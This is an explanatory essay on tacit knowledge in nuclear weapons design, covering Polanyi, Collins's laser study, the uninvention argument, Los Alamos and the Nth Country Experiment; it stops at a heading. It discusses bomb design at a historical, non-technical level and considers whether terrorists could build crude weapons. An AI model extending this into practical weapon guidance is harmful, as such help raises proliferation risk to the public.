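# Tacit Knowledge in Nuclear Weapons Design and Whether the Bomb Can Be Uninvented

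## What tacit knowledge is and what "uninventing" the bomb would mean

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not fully written down, and perhaps cannot, and that they pass on mainly through practice and personal contact. Explicit knowledge consists of words, diagrams, equations or computer code, which anyone can store and copy without the author's help. Making almost anything complicated takes both, and together they make up a team's know-how.

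In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, applied this distinction to nuclear weapons. They argued that if building a bomb depends partly on skills that exist only in the people who have them, then a long enough halt in the work would destroy some of what a later team would need, even if every document in the archives survived. They called this loss "uninvention". Whether they were right matters for nuclear disarmament and for estimating how fast a new state could build a bomb from someone else's plans. The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence, where rivals try to copy what the leading laboratories know how to do.

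The usual example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride cannot explain how they stay upright. Children learn by watching adults, trying, and often falling off, rather than by following a list of instructions. A bus timetable, by contrast, is explicit knowledge, because a stranger can photograph it and learn everything its compiler wanted passengers to know.

### Polanyi's idea

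The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy fairly late in life. He thought philosophers of science paid too much attention to the formulas and reports that laboratories exchange, and too little to the skills people need to work in a laboratory. He summarized this as "We can know more than we can tell," a line Dennis quotes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal. Dennis points out that Polanyi also had a political motive. He feared state planning of science, and no ministry can take science over if only working scientists can have the knowledge that matters.

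In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi wrote that a skilled performer follows rules without knowing them as rules. An apprentice picks up these rules by watching and imitating the master, who may not be aware of some of them. Nobody can write instructions for an art that nobody can specify in detail, so the art lasts only as long as people hand it on. Polanyi concluded that an art which people stop practising for a generation is "altogether lost" (reproduced in *Tacit Knowledge*, a London School of Economics background paper). The argument about the bomb is largely an application of this conclusion.

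It is hard to tell how strong a claim Polanyi meant to make. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott, whose review Ray quotes in *Rethinking Tacit Knowledge*, found Polanyi's book "disordered, repetitive, digressive and often obscure". The weak version of the claim is that skilled people do not need to be able to state their rules, and the strong version is that nobody could ever state them. LSE suspects Polanyi of wanting both. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued against the strong version in 1968, saying that if somebody can do a thing, there has to be an answer to how they do it, even if they cannot give that answer themselves.

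The uninvention argument can survive Fodor's objection, because a skill that nobody recorded is lost when its holders die, whether or not somebody could have recorded it. But this defense relies on the weak reading, in which people could in principle state the rules. A laboratory that expects a halt could then have its staff write them down, and the argument would depend heavily on how well that worked.

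### The laser builders

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, studied scientists' attempts to reproduce a new device, the TEA laser, which is a carbon dioxide laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. He had not heard of Polanyi when he began, and a referee later supplied the term "tacit knowledge". A Canadian defence laboratory first operated a TEA laser in early 1968 and kept it classified until announcing it in early 1970. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, put the cost of the equipment at between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

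In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories the technique had come from. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The British laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or somebody had moved between the two laboratories. Four of the twelve transfers of information that Collins mapped involved a long stay. All the source laboratories had built a working laser. Two people told him of failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

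Contact did not guarantee success either. One group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, could not get it to run, and gave up. Part of the problem was that the experts did not know which features mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. A British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

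Collins gave an even simpler example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People building the laser from a circuit diagram naturally stood its large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser would not fire. Those who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

The study has one big advantage as evidence because nobody could dispute whether a laser worked. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. When Collins moved on to gravitational-wave detectors, he found that physicists disagreed about whether anyone had a working one. Bomb tests are mostly like the laser, in that their results are hard to dispute.

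The study is less clear about why people failed, because the laboratories were competing and held things back. One scientist admitted to telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth", and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article never contains enough for anyone else to do the work. So some of those who failed using the literature did so because its authors had deliberately left things out. Collins's accounts differ on how much the literature contained. In 1974 he wrote that the publications seemed to have no significant information content, but in 2021 he wrote that the journals had held very good information. By the time he published, a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university group was building from it, though they began by telephoning its authors.

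### Three reasons why people leave things unsaid

Collins came to think that his early work had conflated several things. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* separates three kinds of tacit knowledge by what prevents people from telling it to others.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell others but do not. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that the other person needs to know it. The position of the capacitor is an example, since someone could have explained it in one sentence. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, which set out this scheme, gives the example of balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is held by a community, and a person can acquire it only by taking part. Collins's example is a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but judging whether a loaf is good enough depends on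 standards that the baker shares with other people.

Collins thinks science could in principle spell out the first two kinds, but he sees no way to do so for the collective kind with what we now know. He also warns against assigning each craft to a single kind, because any real craft mixes all three. The kinds feel the same to learners because they learn each one by spending time with somebody who has the knowledge. He concedes that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge.

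That concession matters for the bomb because, if most of the unwritten knowledge in a weapons laboratory is relational, careful questioning of the staff before they retire would save most of it. A halt would then destroy much less knowledge than MacKenzie and Spinardi supposed. A spy who asked the right questions could also obtain it. Somatic skill is harder to preserve because somebody has to keep practising it, and collective knowledge requires a whole group to keep working.

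### What a bomb programme has to do

A nuclear weapons programme has four main tasks. It must obtain fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in which the explosive chain reaction takes place. It must design a device that brings this material into an explosive state before the energy released blows everything apart. Most early programmes tried to build an implosion weapon, in which conventional explosives compress the fissile material. Machinists, metallurgists, chemists and electrical engineers then manufacture parts that fit and behave as the designers assumed in their calculations. Finally, the designers test the device to find out whether it works and to take measurements with which to correct their calculations.

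Producing fissile material usually takes most of the money and people. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, building the reactors that made plutonium for the first American bombs required 45,000 construction workers at the peak. Dennis adds some less obvious requirements, such as institutions that can run a very large construction project.

Any of these tasks can require tacit knowledge, and the amount required changes over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine. Sociologists use the term "black box" for equipment or software that does what once took a skilled person. A technique that could once have been easily lost may therefore be available to buy a decade later.

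### The 1995 argument

According to the common view, nobody can lose the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a group of prominent American defence scholars who compared the discovery of these weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo. There is a good deal to be said for this. Textbooks of nuclear physics will not vanish short of a social catastrophe, and the two sociologists agree, as MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their case. They disagree about whether the contents of the textbooks are enough. Their argument runs roughly like this:

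1. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge, and some of the tacit knowledge is specific to weapons.
2. People acquire tacit knowledge through practice and through working beside those who already have it. Documents alone do not pass it on.
3. Skills decay when nobody practises them, and if no newcomers learn them, they die with their holders.
4. Suppose that all design and production stops for long enough ("say, two generations").
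5. By the end of that time the people with the weapon-specific skills have gone. Records and perhaps some old hardware remain.
6. The records were never a complete set of instructions, so nobody can rebuild the weapons simply by copying. Regaining the lost skills need not be any easier than acquiring them was the first time.
7. A later team would therefore have to reinvent the bomb, at least in part. In an "important (though qualified) sense" the halt would have uninvented it.

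Premise 4 is a supposition. MacKenzie and Spinardi say explicitly that they are not discussing whether such a halt is desirable, likely or durable. They also do not derive the figure of two generations, which is twice Polanyi's. The figure seems to mean a gap long enough that no experienced designer is left to teach anyone.

The conclusion also doesn't imply that building a new bomb would be impossible, as the word "uninvention" might suggest. They compare the loss to that of flint knapping, the Stone Age craft of shaping tools by striking flakes off a stone. Industrial societies lost the craft, and some archaeologists believe they have recovered it by trial and error, although nobody can be sure that they knap as their ancestors did. Reinvention need not be slow. In Collins's study, a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building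 the more advanced type of TEA laser.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 1 and the second half of premise 6: how much of the necessary skill is specific to weapons, and how hard that skill is to recover. The paper qualifies both, for instance because a later team would start out knowing that a bomb is possible. Work on disarmament still uses the idea. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the processes that would unmake a state's nuclear weapons complex.

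### How researchers infer tacit knowledge

It is awkward to gather evidence about something that people cannot state. Researchers mostly rely on two signs.

One sign of tacit knowledge is that experts, when asked, fail to state the rules they work by. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories partly for this reason. Such failures are real but weak evidence. An expert who cannot state a rule may never have tried hard to do so, and people whose jobs depend on being irreplaceable have a reason to say they are.

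The other sign is that competent people work from documents and fail, or take far longer than they expected. This looks more objective because it doesn't depend on what people say about their own skill, but a team can be slow for many reasons, most of them unrelated to tacit knowledge. The team may lack crucial drawings because they are secret, or it may be waiting for fissile material. Its government may have given it little money or be in no hurry.

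MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to say how many months or years it takes to design a bomb, because all but one of the programmes they studied also had to produce fissile material, and nobody knows how long the design work would have taken by itself. The exception was the second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, which could draw on the national stock. MacKenzie and Spinardi also raise the possibility that what the first bomb designers lacked was explicit knowledge from another field, rather than tacit knowledge. The physicists may have struggled with problems whose answers were already in the metallurgical literature.

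Collins found the same difficulty with a much smaller piece of apparatus. Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which is roughly how long a crystal keeps ringing after a disturbance. Western laboratories first managed to repeat the measurement in 1999, about twenty years later. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes "at least some" of the delay to the failure to transfer tacit knowledge, so other causes may explain much of it.

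The problem is worse because a lack of tacit knowledge should mainly cause delay. Dennis thinks it would probably not stop a weapons programme, but he expects more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait. A shortage of money or material can also cause delay, so the dates of countries' first bomb tests are weak evidence about tacit knowledge by themselves. Better evidence would come from a team that had the drawings, material and money but still got stuck on the practical work, or from two teams with the same papers, only one of which had met the people who wrote them.

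### Four predictions

If the argument is right, four things should appear in the record. MacKenzie and Spinardi state the first two, and the other two follow from their premises.

1. Documents alone do not make copying quick. A team with a detailed description of somebody else's weapon should still have to repeat much of the original work. This is the weakest of the four tests, because secrecy, scarce material and low urgency all predict slow copying too. A team that had the description and the fissile material, and finished in a small fraction of the original time, would count heavily against the argument.

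2. Copies differ from originals, even when the copyists want an exact duplicate. Lack of urgency does not explain this well. Different raw materials might, and so might a deliberate decision to improve the design, so it matters why each difference arose.

3. Skill decays without practice. An organisation that once made something, kept the records and then stopped should have trouble making it again. Secrecy between rivals mostly drops out here, because the organisation is trying to copy itself. Of the four this comes closest to uninvention, which is the same process on a larger scale.

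4. Personal contact helps. In the 1930s the physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, their machine for accelerating atomic particles. Yet when Merle Tuve, one of the best experimenters of the day, decided to build one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure of it, as Dennis recounts. Programmes with access to such people should do better than programmes that have only the papers. Even a clear result would leave some doubt about the reason, since a visitor can bring along secrets that would have fitted on a sheet of paper as well as skills that would not.

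## From published physics to a bomb: Los Alamos and the Nth Country Experiment

If explicit physics were enough to make a bomb, the scientists who gathered at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in the spring of 1943 should have had a fairly easy job. Los Alamos was the weapons laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, and other sites produced the fissile material. Several physicists expected the job to be easy, but it took thousands of people. Twenty years later, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design one from the open literature, and judged that they had succeeded.

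### What the physicists knew in April 1943

Robert Serber, a theoretical physicist who had worked closely with the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave the new arrivals five lectures between 5 and 14 April 1943. Between thirty and fifty people came. Many had been doing research for the project at separate universities and knew only their own part of it, so they needed an overview of the whole bomb. Edward Condon's notes on the lectures fill 24 pages and became the laboratory's first technical report, the *Los Alamos Primer*.

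Serber explained how a chain reaction grows in fissile material, how to estimate the amount a bomb would need, and how efficiently it would explode. He also discussed the "fizzle", in which the reaction starts too early and most of the material is wasted, and the initiator, which supplies neutrons to start the reaction at the right moment. He described the gun method, which brings the fissile material together by firing one piece into another, and touched on a primitive form of implosion that Richard Tolman had suggested. The basic idea of the bomb was therefore explicit knowledge while the laboratory was still being built.

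The physicists trusted this knowledge, which was correct but incomplete. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist at Harvard, had argued that a fission weapon would be only a tenth as effective as a chemical one. The physicists calculated that it could be at least a thousand times as powerful, and the bombs of 1945 confirmed this. The physicists still had to measure how neutrons interact with uranium and plutonium, but they did not expect the results to change the general picture.

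The US government declassified the whole *Primer* in 1965. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who knew Serber, wrote in 1992 that nothing in it would have been technically useful to a Soviet bomb designer in 1950. This is only weak evidence that the physics was the easy part, because by 1950 any serious designer had better figures than Serber's.

### From 43 people to about 3,000

In May 1942 Oppenheimer wrote that the theoretical problems of the bomb could probably be solved by "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones". That autumn the experimental physicist John Manley drew up the first plans for the laboratory, with a staff of 43: six theoretical physicists with six assistants, twelve experimentalists with fourteen assistants, and five secretaries. Oppenheimer added only a little to this. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, warned his friend Edward Teller against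 joining. As Teller remembered it, Wigner thought the only difficulty was making the plutonium, and that anyone who had enough of it could easily put together a bomb.

The planners foresaw some trouble. Los Alamos Science (1983) quotes the laboratory's official history, in which David Hawkins wrote that by October 1942 the difficulties already seemed large enough to call for a new project. He added that the ordnance work (engineering the weapon) would be impossible without a single organisation in one place. But nobody guessed how big the laboratory would have to be. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of around 3,000.

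The roughly seventyfold increase somewhat exaggerates the planners' mistake. Part of the increase came from a later decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors in Washington State. The project was also in a great hurry and had almost unlimited money, so its managers pursued several approaches at once. A headcount shows that the work was hard, but not what kind of knowledge the first 43 people would have lacked.

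### Missing facts and practical work

The worst crisis at Los Alamos came from a missing measurement. The scientists had at first studied tiny samples of plutonium made in cyclotrons. They expected plutonium from reactors to contain a heavier isotope as well, but in the spring of 1944 they found that this isotope spontaneously emitted neutrons at a much higher rate than they had supposed. A gun-type plutonium bomb would probably fizzle. They abandoned the design in July, and colleagues had to persuade Oppenheimer not to resign. Tacit knowledge had little to do with this crisis, because the planners lacked a number that anyone could copy from a table once somebody had measured it.

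After the gun was ruled out for plutonium, the laboratory turned to implosion, where the gap is harder to classify. Implosion is largely a problem in hydrodynamics, the physics of flowing matter, which most of the staff knew less well than nuclear physics. They had the equations and talent, but at first their work was "too formal and mathematical". Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist, then came to Los Alamos, and discussions with him reportedly produced most of the simple intuitive ideas that gave the group a real understanding of implosion. This looks more like the transfer of tacit knowledge than anything else in the wartime history, since a group that already had the mathematics still needed to talk to a particular person. Yet Taylor evidently could put a lot of what he knew into words. In Collins's terms, some of it was relational knowledge, which a good textbook on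 the right subject might have supplied.

Most of the labour went into practical engineering. The staff had assumed they could buy a gun from the military for the uranium bomb, but the armed forces made nothing fast, small and light enough, so Los Alamos designed and tested most of the gun itself, even with the help of the Navy's senior gun designer. Implosion was harder to engineer, because no earlier use of high explosives, military or civilian, had required such precision. The laboratory used more than 20,000 explosive castings in test implosions over eighteen months and rejected many more as inferior. Electrical engineers had to develop detonators and firing circuits, and metallurgists had to learn to work with plutonium, which nobody had handled in bulk.

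The initiator is an especially good example of the gap between an idea and a working part. Serber had outlined the concept in his lectures, and it did not have to change much, but he remarked in notes added decades later that designing and making the initiator had taken "a great deal of effort".

Calculation could not replace the experiments. A group of women, many of them wives of the scientists, worked through a mathematical model of implosion on hand-operated calculators, each doing one kind of arithmetic and passing the result on. Punched-card machines arrived in April 1944 and sped this up, but the staff did not entirely trust the output. The test implosions looked less reassuring than the model, and for a while nobody could be sure whether some worrying features in the pictures were real or optical illusions. The experimenters had to invent much of the equipment needed to record such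 fast events.

### Tacit skill or another field's textbook

MacKenzie and Spinardi use this history as their first body of evidence. Based on the historical record, they think it unlikely that Los Alamos lacked only explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They treat this conclusion as tentative because the historians who compiled the record were not mainly asking about tacit knowledge.

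Another problem with the inference is that new knowledge isn't necessarily tacit. In 1943 nobody had shaped plutonium or cast explosives to that standard, so the laboratory could not have found the methods in a library or in other departments' textbooks. But much of its work was ordinary research, and its staff wrote down the results. The first project cannot show whether those reports were enough for somebody else, because it had no predecessor to copy.

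Dennis points out that the first bomb-makers had no tacit knowledge of bombs, because none existed yet. They brought skills from other fields, among which he counts amateur radio. He thinks almost every technically minded American man of the time shared this hobby, which taught people to solder, read circuit diagrams, and work out what was wrong with a vacuum tube. Los Alamos also hired an entomologist and other biologists to help study the first specks of plutonium, because they were good at handling very small samples.

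This complicates the case for uninvention. A halt in weapons work would leave biologists' manual skills and expertise in electronics intact, so a later team could draw on such general skills as the first team did. Los Alamos went from Serber's lectures to a successful test in 27 months, having started with no bomb-specific experience. It had extraordinary people and resources, and most later programmes took longer. Still, its record is evidence that a determined state can reinvent the bomb from general skills and published physics, and MacKenzie and Spinardi do not deny this.

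### Three physicists and a library

By the early 1960s American officials worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of additional states would acquire the bomb. President Kennedy said in 1963 that the world might come to have fifteen or twenty nuclear powers. In the spring of 1964, before China's first test, Livermore set out to learn how difficult it would be for such a country to design a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has compiled the fullest account of this project, which became known as the Nth Country Experiment.

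Livermore started the experiment with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. David Dobson had studied beta decay and nuclear magnetic moments at Berkeley, and David Pipkorn had worked on solid-state physics at Illinois. Robert Selden, who had studied liquid helium at Wisconsin, joined in the spring of 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. None of the three had training in hydrodynamics or in the theory of how neutrons spread through matter, and they knew little about reactors. The organisers thought this was typical of the physicists Livermore hired.

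Their task was to produce a credible design for a nuclear explosive with a "militarily significant" yield. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the organisers defined this only loosely, saying that having a small number of the weapons should significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. W. J. Frank was a veteran Livermore weapons designer who edited the experiment's reports.

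The rules were strict about information:

- The physicists could read only unclassified literature.
- They could ask the laboratory's support groups for calculations and experiments, but those groups were to use only information and techniques from the open literature. The physicists got the results of the calculations without the codes.
- They worked inside the laboratory fence with security clearances, because American law treats a weapon design as secret even if its authors took everything from public sources.
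- They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case somebody gave away an answer with a raised eyebrow or a surprised expression.

The committee and the support groups also agreed never to volunteer information. Frank compared them to a New Englander who, asked by a tourist whether a road goes to Boston, truthfully says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the other way. This rule is the experiment's best feature for studying tacit knowledge. Collins's laser builders had depended on visits and telephone calls, during which an expert might notice a mistake that the novice had not thought to ask about. The Livermore physicists had no such help, and they recalled that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem.

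They chose implosion, though they admitted that they could have finished a gun design much sooner. They considered implosion more efficient, a better basis for later weapons, and a more challenging and therefore more appealing problem. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, commented that this was a logical choice for a scientist, but that the government of a real Nth country might care more about quick results.

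The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The physicists completed their first design at the end of 1965, submitted a final report in December 1966, and carried out a "hypothetical test" with the laboratory's help in April 1967. Selden later called it incredible how they kept underestimating the time, as the founders of Los Alamos had also done. But Dobson and Pipkorn had begun half-time, and the total effort up to the final report was only about three person-years. Almost half of that was spent writing reports and other documentation, leaving little more than one and a half person-years for the design itself.

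### The laboratory's verdict

It is harder to establish how good the design was than popular accounts suggest, because government censors removed nearly all the technical content before releasing the documents. Burr (2003) reported in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* that the device would have matched the Hiroshima bomb, relying on two journalists who had interviewed the participants. The claim is based on a conversation that Dobson recalled some 35 years later. He said that after the last briefing at Livermore, Frank told him and Selden that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

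In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, went through the surviving fragments of Eby and Germain's critique and concluded that there was no evidence that the design was a success. The two reviewers wrote that the laboratory's own calculations, made with codes the physicists had never seen, differed from the physicists' numbers, and that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". Wellerstein's hunch was that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, well below the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

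Later releases have weakened his case. In the 1969 document, which the Archive published in January 2025, Frank told his audiences that the experiment had succeeded and that this fact was unclassified. A State Department official who had attended a briefing described the result as a workable design. Dobson and colleagues also write that in April 1967 the laboratory gave the physicists the results of their hypothetical test, and that the committee held a small party to celebrate "N = 6", with a cake that welcomed them to the club. This makes Dobson's memory of having to wait until the end of the lecture tour for the results a little doubtful, but it makes the experiment's success more likely.

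The favourable verdict and the critique are compatible, since a reviewer can think that a device would explode with real force and that its designers lacked good grounds for being sure of its yield. The most reasonable reading is that the design would probably have worked to some militarily useful degree, but that the predicted yield was unreliable. The physicists wrote that "our Final Design is credible without a test", and the reviewers seem to have been less comfortable with that claim.

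Wellerstein's broader point also still holds. He thinks the hardest part of designing a nuclear weapon since 1945 is having good reason to believe it will perform as expected. American designers gained that confidence from test explosions, which they used to correct their calculations. The three physicists produced a design without that experience, but the people at Livermore who judged it sound had plenty. A real Nth country would not have had those people to check its design.

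### What a paper design leaves out

Nobody built anything or made fissile material in the Nth Country Experiment. Frank openly acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately set aside the production of nuclear materials, which he called the first major technical problem, and had ruled out engineering and fabrication so that they could concentrate on design. According to the National Security Archive, the final report was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. But parts made from such a design might not behave as the designers assumed, and most of the effort at Los Alamos had gone into making sure that they did.

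The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops for components and a bunker for diagnostic experiments. The work of three physicists cost almost nothing compared with the plutonium facilities, which an appendix to the summary report priced at about $60 million, with several hundred staff and running costs on the order of $10 million a year.

The support groups are a subtler difficulty. They were supposed to use only published techniques, but they worked at a weapons laboratory and still had the skills they had learned there. If a test they ran for the physicists gave clean results, their experience may have helped, and a new country would lack that experience. The physicists acknowledged the help in their briefing, which included a cartoon of one of them at work with a do-it-yourself kit and a black cat. They were quick to say that the laboratory's staff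 had been more useful than the cartoon suggested. They also listed possible leaks of secret information, both at the laboratory and in the open literature, but censors have removed the details.

When somebody at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed the participants in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) gives the popular conclusion that the three showed the limiting factor to be fissile material, not scientific know-how. This is a fair summary for design on paper, but not for building a weapon, because the organisers had excluded the other kinds of know-how from the start.

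Frank thought that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts, but that "knowledge and understanding" were much harder to transfer. The Archive thinks he was implying what sociologists later called tacit knowledge. He may have been, but his experiment does not fit this reading well, because Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden acquired a good deal of understanding from books, calculations and written answers to their questions, without blueprints or a teacher.

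### Student designs

Amateurs had been producing similar but more modest results since the war. In 1946 a high-school physics teacher in the Midwest reportedly calculated the size of an atomic bomb from the Smyth Report, the US government's published history of the Manhattan Project. Undergraduates at Princeton and MIT later used unclassified documents to draft designs that a source cited by MacKenzie and Spinardi calls roughly feasible. The best-known student designers of the 1970s were John Aristotle Phillips and Dimitri Rotow. Wellerstein notes that critics made the same objection to both students' designs that he makes to the Livermore design, that nobody could be confident it would work. These cases confirm that the general idea of the bomb has long been public, but otherwise add little to the Nth Country Experiment, which had better physicists and much closer scrutiny.

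### The dispute over crude weapons

All of these designers were trying to do roughly what governments do. Governments usually treat their first bomb as a step towards a modern arsenal, and they spend heavily to make sure that the first explosion succeeds. Someone content with a crude and unpredictable weapon might need much less skill. If so, the loss of tacit knowledge would offer little protection, and MacKenzie and Spinardi count this among the main reasons not to exaggerate their conclusion.

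In the 1970s, Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos weapons designer, argued that anyone who obtained fissile material could make a crude but workable weapon with ordinary equipment and public knowledge. John McPhee's book about him, *The Curve of Binding Energy*, brought the argument to a wide audience, and in 1974 Taylor and Mason Willrich published a study of nuclear theft. An important part of his reasoning was that terrorists would have a lower standard of success than an army, because an explosion far too small to be militarily useful could still kill many people.

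Edward Teller, by then the most famous weapons designer in America, dismissed the idea that somebody could secretly develop a nuclear explosive in a garage as a myth. He and Taylor both had the relevant experience, so their authority does not settle the matter. Taylor may also have underrated the difficulty of steps that had become second nature to him, as one would expect from Polanyi's account of skill.

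Taylor later co-wrote a noticeably less alarming assessment. He and his co-authors still thought that a terrorist group with fissile material could build a weapon, but they now stressed that people thoroughly informed in several quite distinct fields would have to take part directly. Written descriptions of the necessary operations existed, they said, but the work was unlikely to go smoothly for anyone without experience of the particular techniques, and even experienced people could run into substantial problems. Although Taylor is usually cited against MacKenzie and Spinardi, this assessment comes close to their position.

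Selden, who later designed weapons and became the US Air Force's chief scientist, took a similar view after the attacks of September 2001. He thought that a terrorist group could build a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. As Wellerstein observes, the Livermore experiment is of little help in judging whether such a group could build a crude weapon, because its rules called for one of military value. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of nobody who had tried to build a crude weapon. They hoped that the later assessment was nearer the truth than Taylor's first one, but accepted that they could not rule out a weapon that took little skill to make.

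### How far the two tests conflict

Los Alamos, with 3,000 people, and the Nth Country Experiment, with three, conflict less than their sizes suggest. The Livermore physicists started from a much better position and stopped much earlier, with a report instead of a bomb. They had two decades of published work on shock waves, explosives, nuclear physics and reactors, and they knew that a bomb was possible. According to Burr, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off", and that this told the world's scientists more than anything else could.

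On the skill of designing, however, the Nth Country Experiment is evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi. In 1944 some of the best physicists in the world needed Geoffrey Taylor to help them think about implosion. By 1966 three newcomers to hydrodynamics could work out a plausible implosion design without meeting anyone like him. Some of what had once required an expert's help had apparently been published, or at least able people could reconstruct it from published work. Those books and journals would survive a halt in weapons work, so a team that started again after two generations could probably produce a first-generation paper design quite quickly, although it would have nobody to tell it whether the design was right.

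The Livermore result does not address the manufacturing half of the argument, and manufacturing was where Los Alamos had needed most of its people. The result does make Oppenheimer's 1942 guess look better than it usually does. He guessed that a handful of physicists would be enough, but he was counting only the staff for the theoretical problems, and for that work he may not have been far wrong.

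## Programmes that started from someone else's bomb design

The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had a library but no bomb design to copy. Four other teams had, or reportedly had, a description of a bomb that had already worked. Spies sent the Soviet Union an account of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945. British scientists who had helped to build that bomb wrote down what they could remember. The founders of the Livermore laboratory could read the Los Alamos files. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a design.

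The historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that no later nuclear state has built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took about three and a half years. If documents were enough, the teams that started from someone else's design should have needed much less time than Los Alamos. Most of the dates in this table come from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

| Programme | Start | First test | Time to first success | Design it could draw on | Experienced people |
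| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | July 1945 | About 3½ years | None | None existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | Spies' description of the Nagasaki bomb | None |
| Britain | 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years | Manual written from memory | Members of the wartime mission to Los Alamos |
| Livermore | September 1952 | March 1953 (failed) | 2½ years | All Los Alamos records, but it chose new designs | A few |
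| Pakistan | About 1974 | 1998 | Unclear | Reported Chinese design | Unknown |

The start dates are partly a matter of choice. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin counted three starts to the Soviet project, in 1940, 1943 and 1945, and considered only the last one serious. Counting from 1943 instead of 1945 would make the Soviet programme look 50% longer.

### What the spies delivered

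Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, ran a small research effort during the war. Stalin made it the state's top priority two weeks after Hiroshima. By then Kurchatov had very good sources at Los Alamos. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had arrived in 1944 with the British delegation and worked on the core and the initiator of the plutonium bomb. Most scientists there knew only their own task, but Oppenheimer drew Fuchs into discussions of every part of the project, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*. Ted Hall, the youngest physicist at the laboratory, also passed on information. Historians only recently identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). But MacKenzie and Spinardi found no Manhattan Project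 veteran who joined the Soviet bomb team.

*Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, says the most valuable information the spies sent was that a gun-type plutonium bomb would fizzle, a fact that fits in one sentence. That discovery had thrown Los Alamos into crisis in 1944. Soviet physicists had discovered spontaneous fission themselves in 1940, but they had no plutonium to measure. Fuchs and Hall both told them they would need implosion.

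Historians disagree about how much else the documents contained. Gordin said in his talk that the two spies conveyed the basic idea of implosion without scales or formulas, and left the Soviets to work out the rest. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), David Holloway, a Stanford historian who interviewed the leading Soviet designers, describes Fuchs's account of the bomb as rather detailed. Holloway is more convincing because the people who built the Soviet bomb told historians that it was "very close" to the American one, with minor differences, and it would have been hard to get that close from a basic idea. Holloway thinks the Soviets probably did not make an exact copy because that would have cost more.

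The Soviet case only weakly supports the expectation that copies will differ from their originals, because the Soviet team produced a bomb very like the original without any contact with its designers.

### Why the Soviet copy took four years

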